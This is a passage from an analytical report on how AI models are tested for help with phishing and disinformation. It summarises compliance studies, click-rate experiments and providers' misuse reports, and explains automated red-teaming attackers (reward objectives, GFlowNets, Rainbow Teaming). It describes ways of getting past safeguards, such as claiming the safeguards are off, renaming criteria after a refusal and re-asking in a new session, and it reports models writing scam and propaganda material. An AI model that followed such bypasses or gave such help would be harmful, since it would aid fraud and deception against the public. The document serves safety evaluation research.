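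Better detection of phishing text would not distinguish authorised exercises from attacks. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how suspicious it found 381 e-mails. It flagged 97.25% of the 363 phishing e-mails and none of the 18 legitimate ones, though 18 is too few to establish that false alarms are rare. The phishing e-mails included 51 that the researchers' AI tool had generated for their own experiment, which a university review board had approved. Claude was asked about signs of deception, which are also present in authorised exercises.

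Evidence from outside the conversation could show whether a request is part of a company's security exercise. A provider could check whether the account belongs to the company, or ask the company to confirm the exercise. In an automated test, the operator can state the request's purpose in the goal, so the judge has that information when grading. A model in ordinary use does not have it, and if it refused every request of this kind, it would also refuse the company's security department.

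Some judges ignore whether a phishing campaign is meant for fraud or for workplace training. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, told theirs to count any phishing message as a failure, even if the model had labelled it as educational. That rule makes sense for their subject, fraud against pensioners, but it would exaggerate the harm in a test that included workplace training.

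### How readily models help

Heiding and Lermen sent 240 requests for phishing messages aimed at older people to six 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model received ten requests that stated the criminal purpose, ten that claimed a legitimate purpose such as research, ten that gave no purpose, and ten that said the safeguards were switched off. GPT-5 and Claude complied least often. Each of the other four models complied with at least 70% of the requests in at least one of these categories.

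With only ten requests of each kind, a single reply changes a model's rate by ten percentage points. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies, and one of the six targets was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model in the same family. All the published examples ask for a single message, so the test measures whether a model will write the text, not whether it will plan a campaign.

Reuters came closer to testing a campaign request in a September 2025 investigation, which Carrier Management (2025) reprinted. Its reporters asked six chatbots for phishing e-mails and for help with a simulated campaign, including when to send the messages and which web domains to use. Grok, Meta AI, ChatGPT and DeepSeek gave detailed advice on running a fraud from start to finish. The reporters did not calculate a success rate, but they found that a chatbot could refuse a request and then fulfil it minutes later in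 a new session. After Reuters told Google what Gemini had written, Google retrained the chatbot but declined to describe the changes.

Developers have since replaced these models. Franco tested newer ones in 2026, as described earlier, but counted phishing together with ransomware, so the results don't show whether the newer models are less likely to write phishing messages.

### How often people click

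Whether a model complies matters more if the resulting messages work. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, agreed to receive what they believed would be targeted marketing. The researchers divided them at random into four groups:

- A control group received an ordinary spam message, which 12% clicked.
- A second group received an e-mail by human experts, which 54% clicked.
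- A third received e-mails that the AI tool had researched, written and sent without help. The click rate was again 54%.
- For the last group, a person could correct the AI's research or wording first, and 56% clicked.

Each group had about 25 people, so one click moved its rate by about four percentage points. The equal rates therefore don't establish that the AI was as good as the experts. The methods also differed, since the experts wrote one e-mail for their whole group and the AI wrote a separate one for each person. The savings from automation are clearer. Researching and writing a comparable e-mail by hand took about 34 minutes per target, while the automated process cost about four cents. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is a journal version with the same click rates, but the experiment dates from 2024.

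For the 2025 investigation, Reuters and Heiding tested chatbot-written e-mails on 108 older volunteers from two organisations in California. From the dozens of e-mails that five chatbots had written, the reporters picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. Heiding sent each volunteer one to three of these, and 12 people, or 11%, clicked.

Carrier Management also cites the security company Proofpoint, whose clients' employees fell for 5.8% of the test e-mails they received in 2024. That is a share of e-mails, whereas the 11% is a share of people, most of whom could have received several e-mails, so the two figures don't show that the chatbots' messages worked twice as well. Heiding and Lermen count 12 successes from 268 e-mails, or 4.5%, slightly below Proofpoint's figure. The study had no group that received e-mails written by people, so it can't show whether AI made any difference.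 Choosing the most convincing e-mails probably raised the rate, but the volunteers knew they were in a study about e-mail, which may have lowered it.

The results also don't show which chatbots write more effective phishing e-mails. Meta AI's messages drew 8 clicks from 91 e-mails, and DeepSeek's drew none from 40. But if every e-mail had a 4.5% chance of drawing a click, 40 e-mails would draw none about one time in six.

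The largest test, by Czybik and colleagues, covered 7,741 university employees. The attackers in their scenario avoid commercial chatbots to stay hidden, so the researchers wrote the personalised e-mails with small models that ran on their own computers. These models searched web pages for information about each person, wrote a profile, chose a plausible sender and composed the message. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personalised e-mails by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Other employees received a generic e-mail written by either a person or GPT-4o.

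| E-mail | Delivered | Clicks | Share of delivered e-mails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The researchers give 10.0% for the first row because they divide by e-mails sent. They conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate, but *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the research institute behind the study, gives the increase as 2.4 times.

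Both figures probably overstate the effect, because everyone who received a personalised e-mail had public information online, while most recipients of generic e-mails had none. The researchers also sent the generic AI e-mail to about 300 people who did have public information. Between 5.6% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on how much information there was, compared with 3.2% of people without any. Recipients of personalised AI e-mails clicked about one and a half times as often as similar people who received the generic AI e-mail. For the generic e-mail written by a person, the same comparison gives about twice as often. These ratios are rough, because the comparison groups had only about 100 people each.

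The AI's personalised e-mails were less effective against the people with the most public information, who clicked 6.3% of the time, compared with over 12% for everyone else in that group. The researchers found that the models paraphrased long profiles and included fewer concrete details in the e-mail. People with a large public presence may also be more careful, though their click rates on generic e-mails were only slightly lower.

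In this test, a person clearly outperformed the AI, unlike in the 2024 study. One likely reason is that the earlier study used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much more capable model. The university's employees had also just received a warning, which may have reduced clicks on every kind of e-mail. Neither result measures what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

Francia and colleagues studied why personal details help or hurt phishing e-mails. They showed 180 working Americans e-mails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs, and told them these were simulated phishing. Participants chose "open the link" for 31.9% of e-mails that mentioned only their workplace, and for 43.0% of those that could also draw on their name, duties, a colleague and a shared project. These are stated intentions, so they aren't comparable to the click rates above. Participants explained that details matching their routine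 made a message believable, while a wrong detail, such as a department that did not exist, often gave it away.

Invented details are common in AI-written phishing. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues generated about 18,000 e-mails from the public Instagram posts of 200 people. A typical e-mail contained one or two facts about its target and many more names and places the model had made up. Participants in a separate study still found such e-mails less suspicious than real phishing. But the researchers never sent the e-mails to the people they were about, who would have been best able to spot the made-up details.

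### Documented misuse

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), one of its reports on accounts it has banned, counts more than 40 networks since February 2024, across all kinds of misuse, and concludes that they mostly used AI to speed up familiar methods. One group of accounts sought help with phishing and scripts. Its targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) links the group to known hackers, partly because someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from the e-mail address behind one ChatGPT account. A judge that reads only the conversation would not have that evidence.

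Other cases involve fraud more broadly. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation, translation and conversations with victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia, using ChatGPT manually alongside an automated chatbot. This romance scam is not phishing in the strict sense, but it requires a similar choice of victims and a similar pretext. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that, in the same round of cases, accounts probably based in China asked for information about people in the United States. Such a request could be the first stage of a phishing campaign, but it could also have other purposes.

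Anthropic told Reuters that it had banned scammers who tried to run phishing campaigns with Claude. Its head of threat intelligence said that people used Claude to make their messages more believable and that AI was appearing throughout the cycle of a scam. Three people whom criminals had forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters that they had routinely used ChatGPT to translate, play roles and answer victims' questions.

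### Criminals and automated attackers

Most of the uses in these accounts are parts of a campaign, and many would be harmless in another setting. A judge would be unlikely to count translating a friendly message as a successful attack. Automated attackers usually start from openly harmful goals instead. For example, Hossain, Ahad and colleagues (2026) combined 125 harmful seed prompts with 912 tactics to produce 114,000 test requests in 14 categories of cyberattack, including phishing. Each seed yields 912 requests, so the size of the phishing category depends on how many seeds concern phishing, not on how often criminals ask for it.

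The scam networks also wanted help keeping a conversation going, perhaps for weeks, while the phishing tests above mostly stop at one e-mail or one click. A developer who used only those tests would learn little about whether a model helps with later replies.

But the published cases are a poor sample of what criminals ask for. OpenAI can describe only the accounts it has detected, and it chooses which to write about. A criminal who runs an open model on a private computer, as in the scenario of Czybik and colleagues, would not appear in any provider's records. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models, so one company may see only part of a campaign. "Help with phishing" can also mean anything from correcting grammar to planning the whole operation, and nobody can say which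 is more common without counts of the requests.

The cases also don't show how much harm the models' help caused. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* repeats OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. The estimate is based on the company's internal data. It counts uses rather than victims, and a single use by a scammer may affect hundreds of people.

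## Requests to design a disinformation campaign

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive. Propaganda promotes a cause or a government, and may be true and openly signed. An influence operation is harder to define by its statements, because it often deceives by concealing who is behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or political outcomes without revealing who is behind them or what those people want. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has a similar definition.

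Neither company's definition requires a false statement. Most campaigns that people call disinformation are influence operations, and their posts may mix lies with opinions and accurate news.

### Actors, behaviour and content

François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, separates three things that can make a campaign deceptive. Manipulative actors run it knowingly and hide their identity or intentions. Deceptive behaviour, such as using fake accounts or paying for engagement, makes a few people look like many. The content itself can be harmful, such as false medical advice or a doctored video. Regulators had concentrated on content, which every user can see, while technology companies had concentrated on behaviour, which they can see in their own data.

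Facebook applied the distinction in March 2019, when it removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines. It said it acted because the people behind them coordinated and used fake accounts, not because of what they posted. Some posts contained hate speech and manipulated images, so the case does not show deception by behaviour alone.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign in which users who were probably in China asked ChatGPT to write comments, in the voices of ordinary Americans, complaining that data centres raise household electricity bills. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the comments beside links to legitimate news stories about electricity prices. An American could have written any of the comments in good faith, and checking the linked stories would not have exposed the campaign.

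The Russian campaign in OpenAI's other report went further by copying real scholarship. Its operators promoted a supposed institute of experts, based in Israel, whose website used a "sovereignty index" to praise Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The site credited one of the copies, about migration, to a professor of food science.

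Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* adds distribution to François's scheme, and Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* adds degree and effect. These additions matter because a campaign can be deceptive in all three of François's ways and still reach nobody.

### The parts of a design request

Most of the plan for an influence operation would look familiar to anyone who has worked for a political party:

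| Part | What the plan settles | Lawful political campaign | Influence operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Whom to address, and what concerns them | Polls, census figures and electoral data | The same |
| Narrative | What the audience should come to believe | The party's own case, often one-sided | The same, sometimes with claims the planners know to be false |
| Identities | Who appears to be speaking | The candidate, the party and real supporters | Invented citizens, journalists or institutions |
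| Channels | Where the messages appear | The party's own pages, advertisements and the press | Fake news sites, or real outlets that hide the source |
| Coordination | Who posts what, and when | Staff and volunteers who know they are taking part | Accounts run by a few people and made to look unconnected |

Anthropic describes a platform that used census figures and voter records to profile voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies, and links it to a technology company in Istanbul. An honest political party might commission much of that work, but not the platform's fake accounts, of which there were about a thousand, or its invented dossiers on an opposition politician.

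To tell a lawful campaign from an influence operation, a judge would need to know:

- whether the people who appear to be speaking exist and have agreed to take part;
- whether the audience can find out who is behind the messages and who is paying;
- whether the planners know that any of their claims are false;
- whether the plan includes hiding the coordination from the platforms.

A request may contain none of this. In Kenya, one user asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 political posts that would look like spontaneous comments from the public. A party office could also ask for 50 drafts to give to real supporters. The instruction to make the posts look spontaneous is a warning sign, but the same user gave Claude the same template to advertise retail brands, and marketing agencies often want their posts to look unplanned. The judge would still need to know who was going to post the political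 comments.

Operators sometimes supply the missing evidence in their own requests. The promoters of the false institute told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. In a case that Anthropic ties to Russian state media, a user told Claude to drop its warnings that certain claims were unverified and to present the claims as confirmed. But incriminating wording is easy to change. When Claude objected to the political criteria in a scheme for grading staff at a radio station in the Central African Republic, the user gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scheme.

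A single fact can also rule out liability under a law. The California statute that François quotes forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them and influence a vote or a sale, but someone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. A judge could therefore check whether a written plan has its bots identify themselves, but could not tell from the plan whether the operator would follow it.

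### The 2024 election test

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Chan and colleagues, 2024) tests how readily models supply the material for such a campaign. Its set of requests, DisElect, covers four stages of an operation: a news article, profiles for the accounts that spread it, posts reacting to it, and replies to those posts. Half of the 2,200 requests concern voting, such as a false election date in a named town, and half concern named members of the British Parliament, such as an accusation of misusing campaign money. The researchers added 50 honest questions about elections to detect over-refusal.

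They sent the requests to 13 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (April 2024), and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort the replies into refusals, soft refusals (which avoid the task without saying so), incoherent replies and compliance. When checked against 100 hand-assigned labels, it identified 98% of the refusals, but 16% of the replies it labeled as refusals were something else.

Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro openly refused more than 10% of the requests in either half. Together, the 13 models refused 12.4% of requests about politicians and 6.8% of those about voting. The five oldest models produced 83.5% of the soft refusals and incoherent replies, which suggests they were unable to do the task rather than unwilling.

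All three models refused more often when the request specified a right-wing speaker than a left-wing one, and more often when the target was a woman or a Labour politician. Llama 2 and Gemma also refused to answer some of the honest questions.

The models may have been less willing to deceive than these results suggest. The requests do not say that the claims are false, and a model cannot know whether a politician really is under investigation. The templates imply that 200 of the requests ask only for a short profile of a resident with certain politics. One of the four topics about politicians, the approval of a nuclear power station, is not much of a scandal. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that much of the material looks innocuous by itself.

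DisElect also leaves out the design work. The researchers had already chosen the audience, the story and the order of the stages, so a model could have complied with every request just by filling in the texts, without planning a campaign.

In a separate experiment, 2,340 people in Britain tried to tell the models' texts from ones that another research team had written for the same requests. Nine of the 13 models passed as human more than half the time on average, and Llama 3 did best at 62%. The models did worst, averaging 44%, on a false claim that the date of local elections had changed, which was shown only to Londoners. Invented local detail may be easier to spot, but some of the texts were refusals, which lowered the scores because they are easy to recognise as AI.

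### Newer models

Controlled tests of newer models are scarce. In Franco's 2026 test, described earlier, fewer than one in ten attacks involving information and politics succeeded. That figure can't be compared with those from 2024, because Franco's attackers were trying to overcome refusals, while Williams and colleagues made their requests directly. Franco also sorted requests by subject, so the rates do not separate requests for a plan from requests for a single text.

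In real cases, models have both refused and complied. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that ChatGPT had refused to plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister for a user associated with Chinese law enforcement. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without its help.

Claude was more helpful to three accounts that Anthropic links to Iranian state propaganda institutions. They obtained campaign plans, operating manuals, sets of false personas, databases of targets and schedules for spreading the material, which cover nearly every part of a design request. All the influence operations in Anthropic's report used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the newer Fable or Mythos-class models.

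Refusals often covered only the worst part of a job. ChatGPT would not write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident for the data-centre campaigners, but it wrote their comments about electricity. Claude refused to name real people as militants for the user in the Central African Republic, who then turned to claims from anonymous sources. A test that counted either refusal as a success would miss the help the model gave with the rest of the job.

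The cases do not show how often the models comply with such requests, because nobody has published how many similar requests they refused. Anthropic also says it chose notable and novel cases rather than typical ones.

### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. In the attitude experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved it.

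| Human persuaders | Shift in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place.

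Speed and volume seem to explain most of the AI's lead. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

The most worrying finding for disinformation is that, across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was wrong (a correlation of 0.05). But the experiment tested arguments for policies, not a deliberate campaign of lies.

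In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, while professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

Most of the change in opinion had faded five to ten months later. Among the people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When the researchers offered the donors a new choice after about four and a half months, they found no remaining effect of either kind.

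A campaign's effect depends on how many people it reaches, how much attention they give it, how much it changes their views and how long the change lasts. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the last two among people who had agreed to take part and typically talked for 14 minutes, whereas most people give a stranger's post a few seconds. Campaign posts are also short, and with short messages the AI only matched the coached debaters.

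The results apply more directly to private conversations. Anthropic describes an operation that it links to an Iranian opposition group. The operators had an AI study about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts and then impersonate him in conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise it wasn't him. The operators had the contacts' attention and trust, whereas the experiments paired strangers. Nobody has reported whether any of the contacts changed their minds.

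### How many people the operations reached

OpenAI and Anthropic rate reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means the material stayed in one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. The table gives the companies' own assessments.

| Operation | Use of AI | Audience | Category | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on data centres and tariffs, from China | Comments and images | Little or no engagement with most posts | One | OpenAI |
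| Political posts in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts | No sign of reaching real people | One | Anthropic |
| Fake news sites run by a French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Little visible engagement | Two | Anthropic |
| Malaysian election platform | Software for targeting voters and running fake accounts | Millions of views by its own unverified count | Two | Anthropic |
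| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Videos on several channels, with no sign of a wider audience | Three | Anthropic |
| False institute promoted from Russia | Social media posts | Few views, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for typical Telegram channels | Low Three | OpenAI |
| Russian-run radio output in the Central African Republic | Scripts, briefings and posts | Daily FM broadcasts, repeated by local outlets | Four | Anthropic |

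The categories describe how far an operation spreads, not whether it changes opinions, and the two companies apply them differently. OpenAI describes Category Three as involving some sign of a real audience, while Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in that category because its videos appeared on several platforms.

Distribution seems to have mattered more than the text. The radio station already had an audience, and so did the Russian state outlets that published other material written with Claude. OpenAI reports that in a network linked to Russia, some posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same AI-written batch received almost none. It attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

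Low figures don't prove that these operations would have failed, because Anthropic banned some accounts before the operators could build an audience. Public view counts also don't measure some kinds of influence. One network, which Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates, wrote testimony to be delivered at the UN Human Rights Council, where a small audience could matter a great deal.

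### Whether AI increases the harm

AI may reduce the labour a disinformation campaign needs. Before the 2016 American election, according to Williams and colleagues, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak. The French agency's network produced its thousands of articles through a single Claude account. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reported a similar commercial service, an "influence-as-a-service" operation that used Claude more than a year earlier. AI also helps operators avoid detection, because a model can word every message differently. Older campaigns often pasted the same message into many accounts, which made them easy to spot.

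Sceptics can use the same comparison. The Russian agency's posts reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, but the French agency's sites drew hardly anyone, so cheaper writing did not bring readers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that how often people encounter a message varies far more than how persuasive it is, and that AI may not be able to reach the people it is meant to persuade. The operation against Japan's prime minister apparently went ahead after ChatGPT had refused to plan it. Using a commercial model can also expose an operation. OpenAI uncovered the false institute by investigating posts that the operators had asked ChatGPT to write.

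The disagreement is largely about whether earlier campaigns were held back by the cost of writers, translators and planners or by the difficulty of getting anyone to pay attention. The published cases provide good evidence that AI removes much of the cost of staff, but little evidence that it helps campaigns get attention. AI is therefore likely to add the most harm where an operator already has an audience but lacks staff, as at the radio station in the Central African Republic.

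## Why attackers repeat themselves and how they are made to search more widely

An attacker model that learns from its own successes tends to converge on variants of a few of them, a problem called mode collapse. The attacker that Perez and colleagues trained repeatedly generated questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, and one of the attackers that Yun and colleagues tested repeatedly generated requests for home addresses. A search that settles on one kind of request reveals little about how the target handles others, such as requests for phishing or disinformation.

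### The training objective

Yun and colleagues write the goal of training as a trade-off between success and natural wording. The attacker should maximise

average judge score − β × distance from the reference model.

The judge's score is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reply is harmful. The reference model is a copy of the attacker made before this training. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large if the attacker often writes text that the reference model would rarely write. Without this penalty, the attacker could drift into gibberish that scores well. β sets the weight of the penalty.

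This objective has an exact solution. The best attacker writes each request *x* with a probability proportional to

P<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) × exp(score(*x*) / β).

P<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) is the request's prior probability, meaning how likely the reference model is to write it. Dividing by the total for all requests makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a reference model writes only three kinds of request, and β is 0.1. The priors and scores below are invented.

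| Kind of request | Prior | Score | Share after training | Score after a patch | Share after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 60% | 0.9 | 84% | 0.1 | 0.2% |
| Phishing | 30% | 0.6 | 2% | 0.6 | 13% |
| Disinformation | 10% | 0.9 | 14% | 0.9 | 87% |

Before the patch, privacy has a weight of 0.6 × e<sup>9</sup>, or about 4,862. Phishing has 0.3 × e<sup>6</sup>, about 121, and disinformation has 0.1 × e<sup>9</sup>, about 810. Each category's share is its weight divided by the total, 5,793.

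Phishing falls from 30% of requests to 2%, even though the judge rates the replies as more likely harmful than not. Its score is 0.3 lower than the others, but dividing by a β of 0.1 makes that a difference of 3 in the exponent, which cuts phishing's share relative to the others by a factor of e<sup>3</sup>, or about 20. A larger β would reduce the effect, but with β at 1, the shares would be about 65%, 24% and 11%, so close to the priors that the attacker would have learned little about what works.

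Disinformation requests score as highly as privacy requests but are six times rarer, because the reference model wrote them six times less often. After the patch, they become the most common kind, though they are no more effective than before. A kind of request that rarely appears among the attacks found may therefore be one that the target handles badly but the attacker seldom tries.

Attackers often repeat themselves more than the formula predicts. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* that an attacker trained with REINFORCE, a basic form of reinforcement learning, ended up producing a single request. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely, so the attacker repeats them and earns more reward for them. It rarely tries other requests, so it has few chances to learn that they would also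 work.

### Seed prompts, instructions and judges

The priors depend partly on the examples the attacker has seen. Before the main training, Lee and colleagues trained their attacker, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, on 3,003 harmful requests from two public collections. Yun and colleagues used a similar warm-up. This step teaches a small model what an attack looks like, but it also teaches the model to favor the kinds of attack that are common in the collections. If few of the 3,003 requests concern disinformation, the attacker starts with a low prior for it.

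An example in the attacker's instructions can have the same effect. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 OpenAI study by Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, the instructions included one example attack. One version of the attacker stayed close to that example through ten successive attempts, although the researchers had asked for something different each time.

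The judge affects the score, which is the other half of the formula. Lee and colleagues used a hate-speech classifier as the judge for two of their targets, and nearly all the attacks they print for those targets demean or threaten a group of people. For the other targets they used Llama Guard, which recognises a wider range of harms, and the printed attacks include requests about falsifying financial records and growing drugs. The targets also differed, so the judge may not be the only reason the attacks did.

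A narrow judge can also lead the attacker to repeat requests that do not work. When Lee and colleagues used the hate-speech classifier against Llama 2, the attacker learned to ask for ways to harm made-up groups of people. Llama 2 refused, yet the classifier scored the refusals printed in the paper between 0.72 and 0.96. Llama Guard scored the same refusals at 0.02 or less. The classifier's input includes the request as well as the reply, so the violent wording of the request probably caused the high scores.

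### Rewards for novelty

The most direct remedy is to pay the attacker for being different. Hong and colleagues proposed such a reward in 2024, under the name of curiosity-driven red teaming. As Lee and colleagues describe the method, it adds three things to the judge's score:

- an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for keeping its choice of words unpredictable;
- a penalty for sharing sequences of words with earlier attacks, measured by a score called self-BLEU;
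- a penalty for resembling earlier attacks in meaning.

The last of these compares embeddings, lists of numbers like those that Perez and colleagues used to group similar questions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 if they point in nearly the same direction. The cosine distance is 1 minus this similarity, and the average distance between pairs of attacks is the most common measure of diversity in this field.

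The method did poorly in later studies that used it for comparison. Lee and colleagues found that it produced no successful attacks on two models with safety training, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. It found effective but less varied attacks on two targets with weaker safeguards. When harmful replies are rare, an attacker may earn the novelty reward much more easily than the reward for success, and so learn to write prompts that are different but ineffective.

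Beutel and colleagues had better results with it against GPT-4 Turbo. Success averaged 69% but varied greatly among the three runs, and the attacks still looked much alike to a human reader. The attacks printed from Yun and colleagues' tests of this method are all requests about weaknesses in computer networks. They name different systems and kinds of intrusion, which is enough to make the texts differ.

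All three studies promoted rival methods, so the researchers may have put less effort into tuning this one. But the weakness that Beutel and colleagues and Yun and colleagues describe is plausible however well the method is tuned, because an attacker can earn the reward for different text while still asking for the same kind of harm.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues instead changed the training objective. Their attacker is a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each item with a probability proportional to its reward. If one attack has twice the reward of another, the attacker should write it twice as often but still write the weaker one.

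The reward *R*(*x*) combines the judge's score with the prior probability, much as in the formula above. Training then minimises this quantity for each request:

(log *Z* + log P(*x*) − log *R*(*x*))<sup>2</sup>

Here P(*x*) is the attacker's current probability of writing the request, and *Z* is a single learned number that estimates the total reward of all possible requests. If the expression is zero for every request, P(*x*) equals *R*(*x*)/*Z*, the request's share of the total reward. If the attacker writes a successful request more often than that, training makes the request less likely, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would make it even more likely.

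Lee and colleagues' formula takes the logarithm of the judge's score, while Yun and colleagues' formula uses the score itself. The difference matters for kinds of request that succeed less often. With β at 0.1, a score of 0.9 counts about 20 times as much as a score of 0.6 in Yun and colleagues' formula, and about 58 times as much in Lee and colleagues' formula.

Training has two stages:

1. The attacker writes new requests, sometimes with extra randomness, and also relearns from a store of earlier ones. The system saves every request that scores above 0.7 and reads naturally enough.
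2. The researchers reset the attacker to its state before the first stage and train it to imitate the saved requests, all of which count equally.

The second stage took about two hours with Llama 2 as the target, compared with nearly 42 for the first, and made a large difference. The table shows success rates for attackers trained against Gemma 2B, both on that model and when the same attacks were used on models the attackers had not been trained against.

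| Training method | Gemma 2B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.8% |
| Novelty reward | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 6.2% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 30.0% | 52.0% | 66.6% |

REINFORCE had the highest rate on Gemma, but it had found essentially one request. Mistral was vulnerable to that request but Llama 3 was not, so we can learn almost nothing from the rates about either model's other weaknesses. A varied set of attacks is more likely to include something that works on other models. In another test, 65% of the attacks from a two-stage attacker trained on Llama 2 succeeded against GPT-4o.

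The first stage is sensitive to β. When Lee and colleagues varied β from 0.01 to 1, the attacker without the second stage lost much of either its diversity or its success. The attacker with the second stage kept more of both.

Sampling in proportion to reward still does not cover the harms evenly. A perfect GFlowNet in the example would produce the 84%, 2% and 14% in the table, because the rewards imply those shares. If the second stage kept only requests scoring above 0.7, it would discard all the phishing requests. Harms that the target handles moderately badly are the most likely to disappear, though a developer may well want to know about them.

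### A grid of risks and styles

Another approach is to define the kinds of attack in advance and require one of each. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) does this with a grid of ten risk categories and ten attack styles, such as role play, slang and emotional manipulation. Each of the 100 cells holds one attack. In this report's terms, the risks are harm categories and the styles are tactics.

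Each step of the search works as follows:

1. The system picks a stored attack at random and chooses a cell to improve, favouring cells whose current attacks have low scores.
2. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the cell's risk, and then its style.
3. If the new text is too similar to the one it came from, the system discards it.
4. The target replies to the new attack.
5. The judge compares this reply with the reply to the attack already in the cell. If the new reply is more harmful, the new attack takes the cell.

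The system chooses the cell before it writes the attack. If the model wrote attacks freely and the system sorted them afterwards, the model's tendency to repeat itself could leave whole categories empty.

The judge compares two replies instead of giving each a score, partly because scores have a ceiling. When Samvelyan and colleagues used scores from Llama Guard, many attacks soon reached the maximum and the search almost stopped. Llama Guard rated these attacks higher than the ones found by comparing replies, but GPT-4 rated them lower, which suggests that the search had adapted to Llama Guard's mistakes.

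After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 rated about 92% of the attacks in the grid as successful against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Reusing attacks from other cells helped, because a trick that works for one crime often needs only small changes to work for another. Two simpler versions, one that wrote every attack from scratch and one that only rewrote attacks within their own cells, had lower success rates.

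The system still tended to repeat attacks despite the grid. Without the similarity check in step 3, success rose to 99%, but the attacks shared far more wording, with a self-BLEU score of 0.79 instead of 0.42. The system had put nearly the same attack into many cells. A full grid may therefore contain far fewer than 100 separate weaknesses, though a developer would still find it useful to know about one attack that works for ten kinds of harm.

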